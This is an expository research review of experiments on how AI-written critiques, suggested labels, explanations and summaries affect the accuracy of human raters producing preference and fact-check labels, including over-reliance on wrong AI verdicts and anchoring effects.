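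Newer models can choose the same response as people and still write a flawed critique. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, studied AI judges that compare two responses, write a critique and give a verdict. When the judge's verdict matched the human one, the critique was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers counted a critique as flawed if it did not match what people had written about the same pair. Another model did the matching, so these figures are estimates.

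In one example, the task is to comfort a friend who has lost a job. The AI judge objects that "I'm so sorry to hear" in response A could sound too sombre, and chooses B. The human critic objects that B brushes aside the friend's feelings with "everything happens for a reason". A rater who sees only the AI judge's objection would think about A's opening phrase instead of B's lack of sympathy.

Wang and colleagues explain that it is easy to choose correctly between two responses for the wrong reason, because even a random guess is right half the time. A developer who selects a critic model by how often its verdicts are correct may therefore choose one that points raters to the wrong faults.

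Developers can reduce these tilts by showing the same number of critiques for each response and starting with the most severe. Wen and colleagues told their critique writers to put errors that affected the final judgment first, and made minor ones optional. Saunders and colleagues found some evidence for judging by severity, since choosing the summary with the less severe fault worked better when people could review eight critiques of each summary than when they saw one.

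### Counting good and bad flips

Suppose raters label 100 comparisons for which an experimenter knows the better response, and they get 70 right without critiques. With critiques, they correct 12 of their 30 errors but switch 6 of their 70 correct labels to the wrong response.

| | Right with critiques | Wrong with critiques | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 64 | 6 | 70 |
| Wrong alone | 12 | 18 | 30 |
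| Total | 76 | 24 | 100 |

Suppose raters label 70 of 100 comparisons correctly without critiques and 76 with them, because the critiques correct 12 labels and make 6 correct ones wrong. Eighteen labels flip, for a net gain of six. Most experiments would not show how many labels flipped. If one group of raters sees critiques and another does not, the experimenter learns only the two totals. Those totals could also result from as few as 6 flips, all of them corrections, or as many as 54, with 30 corrections and 24 new errors.

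Whether critiques help also depends on how accurate the raters were without them. In the example, critiques correct 40% of errors and spoil about 9% of correct labels. If the raters had started with 90 of 100 labels right, the same rates would correct 4 labels and spoil about 8. Gains and losses balance at around 82 correct labels, so critiques that help less accurate raters can make more accurate ones worse.

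Results on accuracy fit this pattern fairly well. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), raters answered questions that an AI model was unsure about, after being given the model's two most likely answers with brief explanations. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points, which could be noise, on questions the AI got wrong. Because these raters had few correct answers to begin with, their accuracy had little room to fall.

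AI recommendations also helped legal reviewers overall in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), since without help the reviewers did worse than the AI on every requirement they checked. Assisted reviewers followed some wrong recommendations on points that unassisted reviewers got right, but they gained more from following correct ones.

In the study by Shi and colleagues, raters started with higher accuracy, and the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Showing raters possible answers lowered overall accuracy by less than one point across all eight tasks, most of which have a correct answer. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points on questions that the assisting model answered correctly when tested separately, and fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions it got wrong. Weighted by the share of questions in each group, this is a gain of about 4.8 points and a loss of about 5.6, although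 the comparison was observational.

An experimenter could see when individual raters change their preference by having them label each pair twice, first without critiques and then with them. But people also change their minds without seeing a critique. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of them. They did so in 73.9% of comparisons where they had first called one response much better, and in 58.6% where they had called it only slightly better.

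These raters changed sides in about a third of comparisons, so 18 flips in 100 could easily occur without critiques. If each rater has a usual choice for each pair and makes it with the same probability each time, that probability must be about 0.8, because two labels would then match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The experimenter would need a control group that labels the pairs twice without assistance, and would have to subtract its flip rate from the rate with critiques.

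Measuring agreement between raters is easier, but it can't show whether a critique moved them toward the better response. Suppose 60% of raters choose response A on their own. Two raters picked at random then agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If a critique of B raises the share choosing A to 90%, they agree 82% of the time, whether A is the better response or the worse one.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found a similar rise in agreement when raters assigned subjective category labels to quotations. All five raters agreed on 8% of items without help and on 38% when the form highlighted labels suggested by an AI. Their labels also moved much closer to the AI's. Raters who see the same suggestions will agree more often even if the suggestions are poor, so a developer who measured quality by agreement would have recorded a large improvement either way.

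### Direct evidence on preference labels

Developers already collect preference labels from raters who have assistance. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build reward models from preference data, raters could consult search engines and chatbots such as GPT-4o and Claude when labelling. For pairs classed as objective, a language model judged in advance whether each response was correct. Raters still read the responses but no longer had to question a chatbot, which made labelling much faster.

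There is little evidence on how AI-written critiques affect preference labels. A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that randomly assigned raters to see critiques, explanations, verdicts or nothing, and then compared their preference labels. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques made no significant difference when raters compared pairs of programming solutions, but their test measured whether raters identified the correct solution, not which one they preferred.

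The nearest recent study is one part of the work by Shi and colleagues. They took 800 pairs of chatbot replies from AttuneBench, a collection in which users had chosen between two replies during a conversation. New raters chose between the same replies, and the researchers took a majority vote of three for each pair. They then measured how often the vote matched the original user's choice. On the 412 pairs they held back for testing, the results were:

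| Assistance | Votes that matched the user's choice |
|---|---|
| None | 46.1% |
| Possible answers, each with a reason | 50.2% |
| Task divided into small questions, many already answered | 44.7% |

The margins of error overlap, and none of the groups clearly did better than chance. This is probably due in large part to the new raters not having seen the earlier conversation. The groups also took part in separate studies, with 73 raters working without assistance and 77 and 145 working with it. The figures therefore don't show whether assistance brings raters closer to what users want.

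The results suggest that assistance changes raters' choices. Raters who saw possible answers got them in random order, without the model's ranking or confidence. Even so, when the model had ranked the wrong answer first and the user's choice lower down, only 16% of the raters who picked one of the listed answers picked the user's choice. In a roughly comparable case, unassisted raters' votes matched the user's choice about 36% of the time on test pairs where the same model, working alone, had missed it. The two figures cover somewhat different sets of pairs, and the second counts votes instead of individual raters, but the gap is large enough to suggest that raters could tell from the reasons which reply the model favoured.

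Spending longer on the task did not protect raters from this. In another example, which Shi and colleagues chose for its large effect, a user worried that writing for streaming services had changed the art. Reply A addressed the point, while reply B began with generic reassurance. Three unassisted raters took between 27 and 80 seconds and chose A, as the user had. Three raters with the divided task took between 57 and 347 seconds and chose B. The assistant had already answered that B gave the more empathetic reassurance and was better overall. It had also noted that the two replies had the same middle and ending, but this did not change its conclusion.

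In the same study, when unassisted raters and Claude Sonnet 4.6 disagreed about nearly identical replies, the raters matched the user's choice in 42 cases and the model in 25. When they disagreed about other pairs, the model matched the user's choice in 75 cases and the raters in 28. If this pattern holds elsewhere, deferring to an AI may do the most harm to labels on close comparisons, where the human label carried information that the model lacked. These labels may also be the easiest to flip, since people often change their minds about slight preferences even without assistance.

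## When do raters follow an assistant that is wrong?

An assistant that makes mistakes can still improve labels if raters gain more from its correct advice than they lose from its errors. Suppose the assistant is right on a fraction q of the items that raters judge. Its advice raises their accuracy by g percentage points when it is right and lowers it by h points when it is wrong. The overall change in accuracy is then:

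q × g − (1 − q) × h

This is positive only if q is greater than h / (g + h). For example, if g is 12 and h is 18, the assistant has to be right more than 60% of the time. An assistant that is right 80% of the time would add 6 points, and one that is right half the time would subtract 3.

By this formula, the possible answers in the study by Shi and colleagues could have raised overall accuracy only if the assisting model had been right on more than about 69% of the questions, but it was right on roughly 65%.

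The relevant q is the assistant's accuracy on the items raters actually see. If a developer lets an AI handle the easy items and sends people the hard ones, the advice those people see will be much less reliable than the AI's overall accuracy suggests. A developer cannot work out q, g or h from preference labels alone, so the best evidence on over-reliance comes from experiments that measure accuracy.

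### Ten versions of one fact-check

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most informative of these experiments. Their raters checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to users. Three specially trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence, and the majority label served as the correct answer.

The researchers had their AI fact-checker check every sentence 50 times and discarded attempts in the wrong format. They used the most common verdict as the AI's rating, and the share of remaining attempts that agreed with that verdict as its confidence. The confidence score was a fairly good guide to accuracy. Across all sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters working alone. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better.

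Jain and colleagues tested assistance mainly on these uncertain sentences. They divided raters from the recruitment site Prolific into ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group worked alone, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's work. The form warned them in several places that the material could be misleading. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters in three of the groups.

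| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% can be calculated from the other two figures in its row. The study gives the unassisted accuracy as 69.3% in one caption but 67.3% in the appendix. The appendix figure agrees with the figures for right and wrong verdicts.

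Explanations with verdicts had the largest effects in both directions, raising raters' accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right and lowering it by about 16 when it was wrong. At those rates, the AI had to be right more than 53% of the time for the explanations to help overall. It was right slightly more often than that, and raters gained about 2.5 points overall, a difference that could easily be noise. A developer who saw only this total could miss that raters did worse than chance on the sentences the AI got wrong.

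However, raters were more likely to accept the AI's advice when it was correct. On balance, correct advice fixed about half of the errors they would have made alone (15 of 29 points), while wrong advice spoiled about a quarter of the judgments they would have got right (16 of 62 points). The two effects were similar in points because there were more correct judgments to spoil than errors to fix.

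Quoted evidence was the only kind of assistance that significantly improved overall accuracy. It added 8 points when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when the AI was wrong, probably because the AI could find a useful quotation and then misread it. In the insulation example, an assistant might quote the warning on page 71 and conclude that a mild winter makes no difference. A rater who sees only the quotation can reach a better conclusion than the assistant. Selecting the quotations also mattered, because raters who saw the search results with no quotations selected were right 68.7% of the time, about the same as those working alone.

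When measuring over-reliance, Jain and colleagues counted the AI as wrong whenever its final verdict was wrong, even if most of the material it had gathered was sound. They acknowledge that checking each piece of the assistance separately would be more accurate.

The experiment shows less clearly which part of an explanation misleads people. Raters over-relied on verdicts that came with evidence and reasoning, and also on verdicts that came only with a confidence figure. A verdict alone, or reasoning without a verdict, did not significantly lower accuracy on cases the AI got wrong, but the largest of these estimated reductions was almost the same size as the significant one for a verdict with a confidence figure. The results are therefore weak evidence that a bare verdict is safe, and even weaker evidence about a pre-filled label, which a rater has to change to disagree.

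Another group of raters saw a one-turn debate, in which one full fact-check argued that the sentence was accurate and another argued that it was inaccurate. These raters were right 64.9% of the time, the lowest figure of the ten, although the difference from unassisted raters was not significant. The debate didn't cause over-reliance, but it also didn't help when the AI was right. Jain and colleagues had not trained the model to argue for both sides, and the text was twice as long as in any other condition, so raters may have ignored it. Better and shorter arguments might help raters more.

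Carelessness doesn't fully explain why raters followed wrong verdicts. Every kind of assistance increased the time they spent on each sentence. The researchers also tried doubling the hourly pay of raters who got at least 80% of their judgments right. The bonus raised unassisted raters' accuracy on sentences the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%, so they could do better when they tried harder. But raters who saw explanations with verdicts still did significantly worse on these sentences than unassisted raters with the same bonus. Earlier research had found that higher rewards reduce over-reliance, but this experiment did not replicate that.

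### Sending people only the uncertain items

If people do better than the AI where it is unsure, a developer can combine their strengths by keeping the AI's confident ratings and sending the rest to raters. Jain and colleagues compared three ways of rating the full set of sentences:

- The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time.
- With the 280 uncertain sentences sent to unassisted raters, accuracy was 89.3%.
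- With the same sentences sent to raters who saw quoted evidence, it was 91.3%.

In the last two cases, a majority vote of raters decided each uncertain sentence. Only about one in seven sentences was uncertain, so raising overall accuracy by two points required a much larger improvement on those sentences. The majority was right on 71.3% of them without assistance and on 84.5% with evidence.

Some of this improvement probably came from practice. The unassisted ratings came from the first wave of the study, while the group with evidence worked later, and everyone who had taken part before could join it. In a third wave, when more of the raters had experience and both groups worked at the same time, the gain from evidence almost disappeared. Sending raters the uncertain sentences gave an overall accuracy of 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with evidence. The waves are hard to compare exactly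 because they differed in how many people rated each sentence, but the researchers also suggest that practice may have contributed to the 91.3%.

They also chose the 62% cut-off because it gave one of the best results on the same sentences they used to report accuracy. A developer who fixed the cut-off in advance and applied it to new sentences might gain a little less. The finding that routing beats the AI alone is better supported, since it held in both waves that tested it.

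Routing cases to people by the AI's confidence only works if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. If an AI fact-checker were confident in its worst errors, people would never review them.

### Practised raters had more to lose

Unassisted raters in the third wave were right on 74.1% of the uncertain sentences, up from 67.3% in the second. Seeing evidence no longer made a significant difference to individual raters' accuracy. Those who saw the whole fact-check, including verdicts and confidence, were right 70.0% of the time, significantly less often than unassisted raters. The AI's advice was the same as before, but the raters had less to learn from it.

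A simple model shows how practice can turn harmless advice into harmful advice. Suppose raters accept the AI's verdict on a random share f of the items and judge the rest on their own with accuracy a. Their total accuracy is f × q + (1 − f) × a, so the change caused by the assistant is:

f × (q − a)

Raters who defer in this way gain only if the AI is more accurate than they are. In the third wave, the AI was 13.6 points less accurate than the raters on the uncertain sentences. If raters had deferred to it at random on 30% of those sentences, their accuracy would have fallen by 4.1 points, the same drop that Jain and colleagues measured. A fairly modest amount of deference can therefore undo the benefit of practice. The matching figures don't prove that raters deferred at random, and in the second wave they clearly did better than random deference would predict.

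A developer therefore can't assume that an assistant's test results with newcomers will hold for the same people a few months later. Raters in the third wave could have taken part in earlier waves and in other teams' fact-checking projects, so the study doesn't show how much practice cancels the benefit.

Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than an AI about what people prefer. If they are right, the same formula implies that a rater who defers to the AI on a pure matter of taste can only lose accuracy. The argument applies less well to a choice that rests partly on facts, such as the one between the insulation summaries. Even then, the experiment suggests that the developer should show the rater page 71 without the verdict.

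### Why wrong explanations convince people

An earlier experiment found the same pattern with a much weaker model. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether factual claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia pages to fool readers. For each claim, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) received ten Wikipedia passages and wrote a short explanation of whether the claim was true. Its verdict was right on 78% of the claims.

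Each participant judged 20 claims with one of five kinds of help. The table's columns group the claims by whether ChatGPT's ordinary explanation gave the right verdict, even for participants who never saw that explanation.

| What participants saw | Accuracy, explanation right | Accuracy, explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
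| Both the passages and the explanation | 87% | 43% |
| One explanation for each side | 73% | 56% |

Overall, participants were right 74% of the time with ChatGPT's explanations, 73% with passages, and 59% with only the claim. They took about one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with passages. Explanations therefore look like the better choice on average accuracy and time, but on the roughly one claim in five where ChatGPT was wrong, participants who saw its explanation were right only 35% of the time.

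That 35% is uncertain. Each group had only 16 people, and the difference from people who saw the claim alone is about 1.7 times its standard error. But the larger Google DeepMind study found a harm of similar size.

The table also helps explain why the two studies seem to favour different kinds of assistance. Compared with passages, explanations were 8 points better when ChatGPT was right and 19 points worse when it was wrong. By the break-even formula, explanations are better on average only if the assistant is right more than about 70% of the time. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the threshold is about 74% for explanations that included verdicts, compared with evidence alone. ChatGPT's accuracy of 78% was above its threshold, and the Google fact-checker's accuracy of 60.5% on uncertain sentences was below its own. The two thresholds are probably this close partly by luck, since the tasks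 and models were different.

Jain and colleagues found that some kinds of assistance helped raters more than evidence did on sentences where the AI was more confident. But the AI alone was more accurate than the people it was assisting on those sentences, so there was the least reason to ask a person about the items where verdicts were most useful.

Participants in the experiment by Si and colleagues also described how they made each decision. Many accepted wrong explanations because the explanations sounded convincing, especially when they included quotations from the passages, or because the participants knew nothing about the subject. Participants spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones, which suggests that the errors did not make them suspicious.

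When people did reject a wrong explanation, the most common reason (41% of cases) was that it contradicted itself. One claim was that Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and been buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, then explained that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. One participant noticed that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim. A newer model would probably contradict itself less and be wrong less often, but its wrong explanations could be harder to recognise.

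Giving people the source passages along with the explanation didn't reliably protect them from ChatGPT's mistakes. Participants who had both took slightly longer than those who had only the passages, and most of them said they relied on the passages. Yet on the claims ChatGPT got wrong, they were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for those who had only the passages. The groups were small, so that difference may be noise, but there is no sign that the explanation helped on these claims.

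Seeing an explanation for each side removed the over-reliance, and participants were right 56% of the time when the ordinary explanation was wrong. But their accuracy when it was right fell to 73%, because they now had to choose between two arguments. ChatGPT could make the false side sound plausible by inventing facts. For example, it supported a claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins by simply stating that he does, while its opposing explanation correctly put him fifth.

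### Explanations without a more accurate AI

In many studies, people become more accurate when an AI explains its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) points out that the AI in these studies was usually far more accurate than the people, so anything that made them follow it more often would have raised their accuracy. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI's help. They would have matched the AI's 87% by accepting every recommendation.

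To test whether people understood an AI's advice or just followed it, Bansal and colleagues used an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. In the study, 1,626 people either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from law school admission tests. Those who had the AI's help always saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words or phrases. For the logic questions, it was a short argument based on expert solutions, and one of the researchers wrote equally polished arguments for the wrong answers.

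Showing participants only the AI's recommendation and confidence improved their accuracy. On beer reviews, participants were right 82% of the time without help and the AI was right 84% of the time, but together they reached 89%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy further on any of the three tasks, and on beer reviews it was 88%. On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the effects nearly cancelled out. Showing an argument for the alternative answer when the AI was unsure made people agree with the AI less often on those items but did not significantly improve their accuracy.

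The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, participants who saw an explanation did 5% better than those who saw only the AI's confidence. Most people working alone could judge these reviews correctly, so the AI's mistakes were easy to notice. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants became more sceptical of the AI after seeing a few clear mistakes.

If so, raters may be most vulnerable when an assistant is wrong only about things they find difficult, because they won't see it make an obvious mistake, such as misreading a simple sentence, that would lead them to doubt its later comments. The participants also learned the correct answer after every item, which made the AI's mistakes easier to learn from. Raters who give preference labels usually can't get this feedback.

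### Better than people alone, worse than the AI alone

The pattern in these experiments is common in a much wider range of work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. They tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

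The AI systems in those experiments were mostly older kinds that do not write text. An update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers generative AI and includes 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI help did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But only 171 of the comparisons had results for the AI alone, and in those, people with AI help did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations.

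The update also found that AI help improved people's performance most when the AI was the stronger of the two. This is consistent with the 2024 result, which used a different comparison. A person who follows a more accurate AI most of the time will do better than an unassisted person but worse than the AI. Under the formula for random deference, the accuracy of someone who defers part of the time always falls between their own and the AI's.

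Whether assistance appears to work can depend on what a developer compares assisted raters with. On tasks with a right answer, they will often be more accurate than unassisted raters, but they are much less likely to be more accurate than the AI's own labels, which are also cheaper. Jain and colleagues avoided this problem by giving people only the items where the AI was weak. The update gives some support to that approach, because combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task.

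Other findings in the update are harder to apply to raters. Studies in which the AI gave explanations found larger improvements over people working alone. This doesn't conflict with the results of Bansal and colleagues, because an average over right and wrong advice can rise even when explanations make errors more convincing. Vaccaro and colleagues describe the evidence for this link as exploratory, and it may come from other differences between the studies. They used AI agents to find the papers and extract the results, with only small checks by people. The experiments also varied widely, and their outcomes included speed and creative quality as well as accuracy, so neither average can predict how an assistant will affect a particular labelling task.

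### What experiments on persuasion can add

Participants in all the fact-checking experiments knew they had to find the right answer. Recent persuasion research gives some idea of how AI-written arguments affect people who are not checking them. In four experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models and people argued for positions on British policy or asked for charitable donations. The 6,923 listeners did not know whether they were talking to an AI.

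On a scale from 0 to 100, the models changed listeners' agreement with a policy by 8.2 points more than members of the public did, and by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. The models' advantage over the debaters, even after the debaters were coached, disappeared when the researchers made the models write as briefly and slowly as people. The unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted ones made about 12.

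Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted attitude change better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

A similar weakness in raters would be a serious problem for critiques, because a critic model can easily produce a long list of specific claims. The experiments don't show that raters have it to the same degree. Hackenburg and colleagues measured policy attitudes and donations, not judgments of AI outputs or choices between two responses. Their participants had no correct answer to find and were not asked to verify what they read, and the researchers had told the models to persuade them. A rater reading a critique usually has the response in front of them, may be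 able to look up its sources, and knows that an AI wrote the critique.

Most of the change in attitudes had also faded when the researchers contacted listeners again, usually about ten months later. In the policy experiments, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading would do little to help a developer collecting preference labels, because raters give them soon after seeing the argument.

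## Does the assistant's framing steer the rater's judgment?

An assistant can change a preference label without stating anything false. In the insulation example, it could lead a rater to choose summary A, which omits the caveat on page 71, in at least three ways.

- **A suggested label becomes the starting point.** The form opens with "A slightly better" already marked. The rater then asks whether that mark is reasonable instead of which summary is better, and on a close comparison more than one mark is reasonable.
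- **A critique directs attention.** The critic model makes three accurate comments about summary B: its sentences are stiff, one paragraph is too long, and it has no headings. The rater checks the comments, agrees with them, and ends up comparing the summaries on style.
- **A summary limits the facts.** The rater sees a one-page digest that correctly reports the fall in heating bills but leaves out page 71, so the caveat in summary B looks like an invention.

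A developer checking the assistant's statements would find no errors in any of these cases. Comments on style may also reinforce a bias raters already have. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that people comparing responses full of factual statements may give too much weight to how well they are written.

### Suggested labels

Researchers knew about this problem before modern chatbots. To build collections of sentences with their grammar marked, linguists often have a program mark each sentence first and then have people correct the result. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) found that the program's output anchored the people who edited it. The edited annotations were worse than ones people made from scratch, and they made the program look more accurate than it was.

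*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* found much the same with a language model and more subjective labels. In its main experiment, raters read 200 quotations from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, and chose from 20 labels, such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Five raters judged each quotation, and a label counted if at least three applied it. Some raters worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4.

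| | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GPT-4's labels that the majority also gave | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's average score against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Quotations labelled "Basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

The score in the second row runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision with recall. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so the whole rise from 0.47 to 0.79 came from changes in the labels used to grade them. The score for Meta's Llama rose about as much when raters saw its suggestions.

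Working alone, the majority of raters would not have chosen about 60% of the labels GPT-4 suggested. Assuming raters kept all the suggested labels they would have chosen anyway, they adopted roughly 70% to 80% of the rest. These changes were large enough to alter the conclusions a reader would draw from the data. Among the personal motives for vaccination, "Basing decisions on data" rose from least common to joint second most common.

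Telling raters that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference to how many they accepted. Raters took longer with suggestions, though they may have spent part of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Raters who saw suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they did no better on test questions with widely agreed answers. Developers therefore can't treat raters' confidence as evidence that suggestions have improved the raters' work.

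The quotations had no independent set of correct labels, so GPT-4 may sometimes have been right where unassisted raters were wrong. The researchers point out that it may also have interpreted some labels differently. On "Health Education & Support", GPT-4 scored 0.20 against unassisted raters and 0.76 against assisted ones, apparently because the assisted raters had moved towards GPT-4's interpretation of the label.

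These raters sorted quotations into categories and did not choose between responses. But the same circularity would arise if a developer tested an AI judge on preference labels from raters who had seen the judge's verdicts before labelling, because the test would partly compare the judge with itself.

### Checking a suggestion against the facts

The rating task in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) did have correct answers. The 2,784 raters looked at tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. For each table, they saw a figure for a particular year and type of emission, "according to the AI", and judged whether it was correct. The researchers had actually chosen the figures by hand to imitate errors that language models make.

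Every rater checked ten tables. The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong, to create a good or bad first impression. Of the other seven, which the researchers used to measure performance, four were wrong. Raters missed some kinds of error much more often than others:

| Error in the suggested figure | Raters who accepted it |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits or an invented figure | 18% |
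| A real figure from the wrong year or type of emission | about 23% |
| A figure that did not meet the rules for a valid answer | 69% |

Raters caught most of the errors they could see by comparing the suggestion with the table, but missed most of those that required applying a rule, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. If the same happens with preference labels, raters would correct a pre-filled "A better" when A contains an obvious mistake, but would be less likely to change it when A is merely less complete than B and the instructions put completeness first.

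The experiment had no group without suggestions, so it can't show how many of these errors the suggestions caused. The rules may simply have been hard to apply. Raters didn't accept every suggestion, and only 21% accepted one that was correct for a technical reason few people would know. Overall accuracy was about 67%, higher than the 43% a rater would have scored by accepting all seven suggestions or the 57% by rejecting them all.

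Half of the raters had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. This extra work made them reject fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other raters, and the difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for characteristics such as age and attitudes to AI.

Raters would probably change fewer pre-filled preference labels if the form asked for a written reason each time. On matters of taste, the developer could not tell whether fewer changes meant fewer mistakes. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct them, so that raters don't create extra work for themselves by disagreeing.

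Neither the first three suggestions nor a bonus for the most accurate tenth of raters made a meaningful difference. The first result seems to conflict with Bansal and colleagues' idea that clear mistakes make people more sceptical of an AI. But these raters, unlike theirs, never learned the correct answers, so any errors they didn't notice gave them no reason to become sceptical.

Raters' attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of them had answered six questions about AI and automation. The more sceptical half caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. The pattern remained after the researchers accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. But they could not assign attitudes at random, so some other difference between the raters may explain it.

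Sceptical raters also did better partly because more than half of the seven suggestions were wrong. A rater who is five percentage points more likely than a trusting one to reject any suggestion, right or wrong, would be more accurate if most suggestions were wrong and less accurate if most were right. The finding therefore gives little reason to hire only sceptics to work with an assistant that is usually right. It gives more reason to expect that the same pre-filled labels will produce different data from different groups of raters, even when the answer is a figure in a table.

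### Which faults the rater looks at

The clearest evidence that a critique directs attention is still Tufano and colleagues' code-review experiment, in which developers rarely found planted issues that GPT-4's review had missed. That experiment measured whether developers found flaws, and there is much less evidence on how a critique's choice of topics affects an overall judgment. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) report a small trial with one research paper, which the machine-learning conference ICLR had rejected in 2025. ChatGPT wrote a detailed critique of the paper without rating it. Four researchers, none of whom had reviewed the paper before, then rated it using that critique. They could also consult the paper, and two did.

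The conference's original four reviewers gave the paper 3, 6, 6 and 8, where 3 is a clear rejection and 8 is a clear acceptance. The new group, which saw the critique, gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, the scores just below and just above the acceptance threshold. Wang, Spinde and colleagues suggest that the long shared list of strengths and weaknesses may have anchored everyone near the borderline. They also think a detailed critique can influence which issues people attend to, but they infer this from the ratings and did not measure attention directly.

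With one paper and four people, the narrower range could be chance. The two groups also had different members, and the original ratings came after the paper's authors had replied to the reviews. Besides listing issues, ChatGPT was also asked for an overall conclusion, and it called the paper's contribution timely and important. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of choosing the topics from the effect of stating an opinion.

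When ChatGPT rated the paper from its own critique, it gave an 8, a clear acceptance. Four people using the same list of points reached a borderline rating. A critique may therefore influence which points people consider without persuading them how much each one should count. This influence would be hard to detect, because a developer who looked for raters copying the assistant's verdict would not find any.

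People may not notice that they are being steered. All four researchers found the task easier than an ordinary review, and three thought it improved the quality of their work. The fourth, one of the two who had consulted the paper, thought it made the work worse and worried that the critique might be biased.

A comparison of two chatbot replies about music and hormones in the study by Shi and colleagues shows how an assistant's framing might steer preference labels. The choice otherwise depended on tone, but an AI-written objection directed attention to one odd sentence, a question about a movie. This is a single case, and the raters also saw other AI-written reasons, so the objection may not have been decisive.

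### Summaries that stand in for the source

Even a careful rater can reward an error when judging a response against a summary of the source instead of the source itself. OpenAI accepted this risk in 2021 when it trained a model to summarise novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) estimated that a person took more than 12 hours on average to read a whole book and over an hour more to write a summary. The whole task took more than 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks they used instead.

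The researchers split each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens (words or pieces of words). A model summarised each passage, then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. At each level, raters chose the better of two summaries, and the researchers trained a reward model on their choices.

These were real preference labels, but above the lowest level the raters were comparing summaries of summaries. The researchers told them to judge each one only against the text the model had received, so a summary counted as accurate if it matched the summaries below it, whether or not those matched the book.

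The assistant's framing can hide several kinds of error. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and described a marriage proposal. Suppose a rater at the next level compares one summary that mentions the proposal with another that leaves it out. The instructions penalised leaving out important events, and a marriage proposal is an important event, so the rater would follow them correctly by preferring the summary with the false statement.

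Omissions are even harder to notice. A rater who doubts a statement could trace it back through the lower summaries to the book, but has no statement to trace when a detail is missing. The summary of an early chapter in a mystery may leave out a detail that seems trivial until the last chapter explains it. Wu and colleagues also describe resentment that builds through small incidents, each too minor for a chapter summary even though together they form a major theme.

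Wu and colleagues checked the finished summaries against whole books by having two people read each of 40 recent books and rate the model's summaries. These ratings were significantly lower than those for any of the separate stages, which they attribute to errors accumulating from one level to the next. The comparison gives some idea of how much the separate judgments missed, although summarising a whole book is also a harder task.

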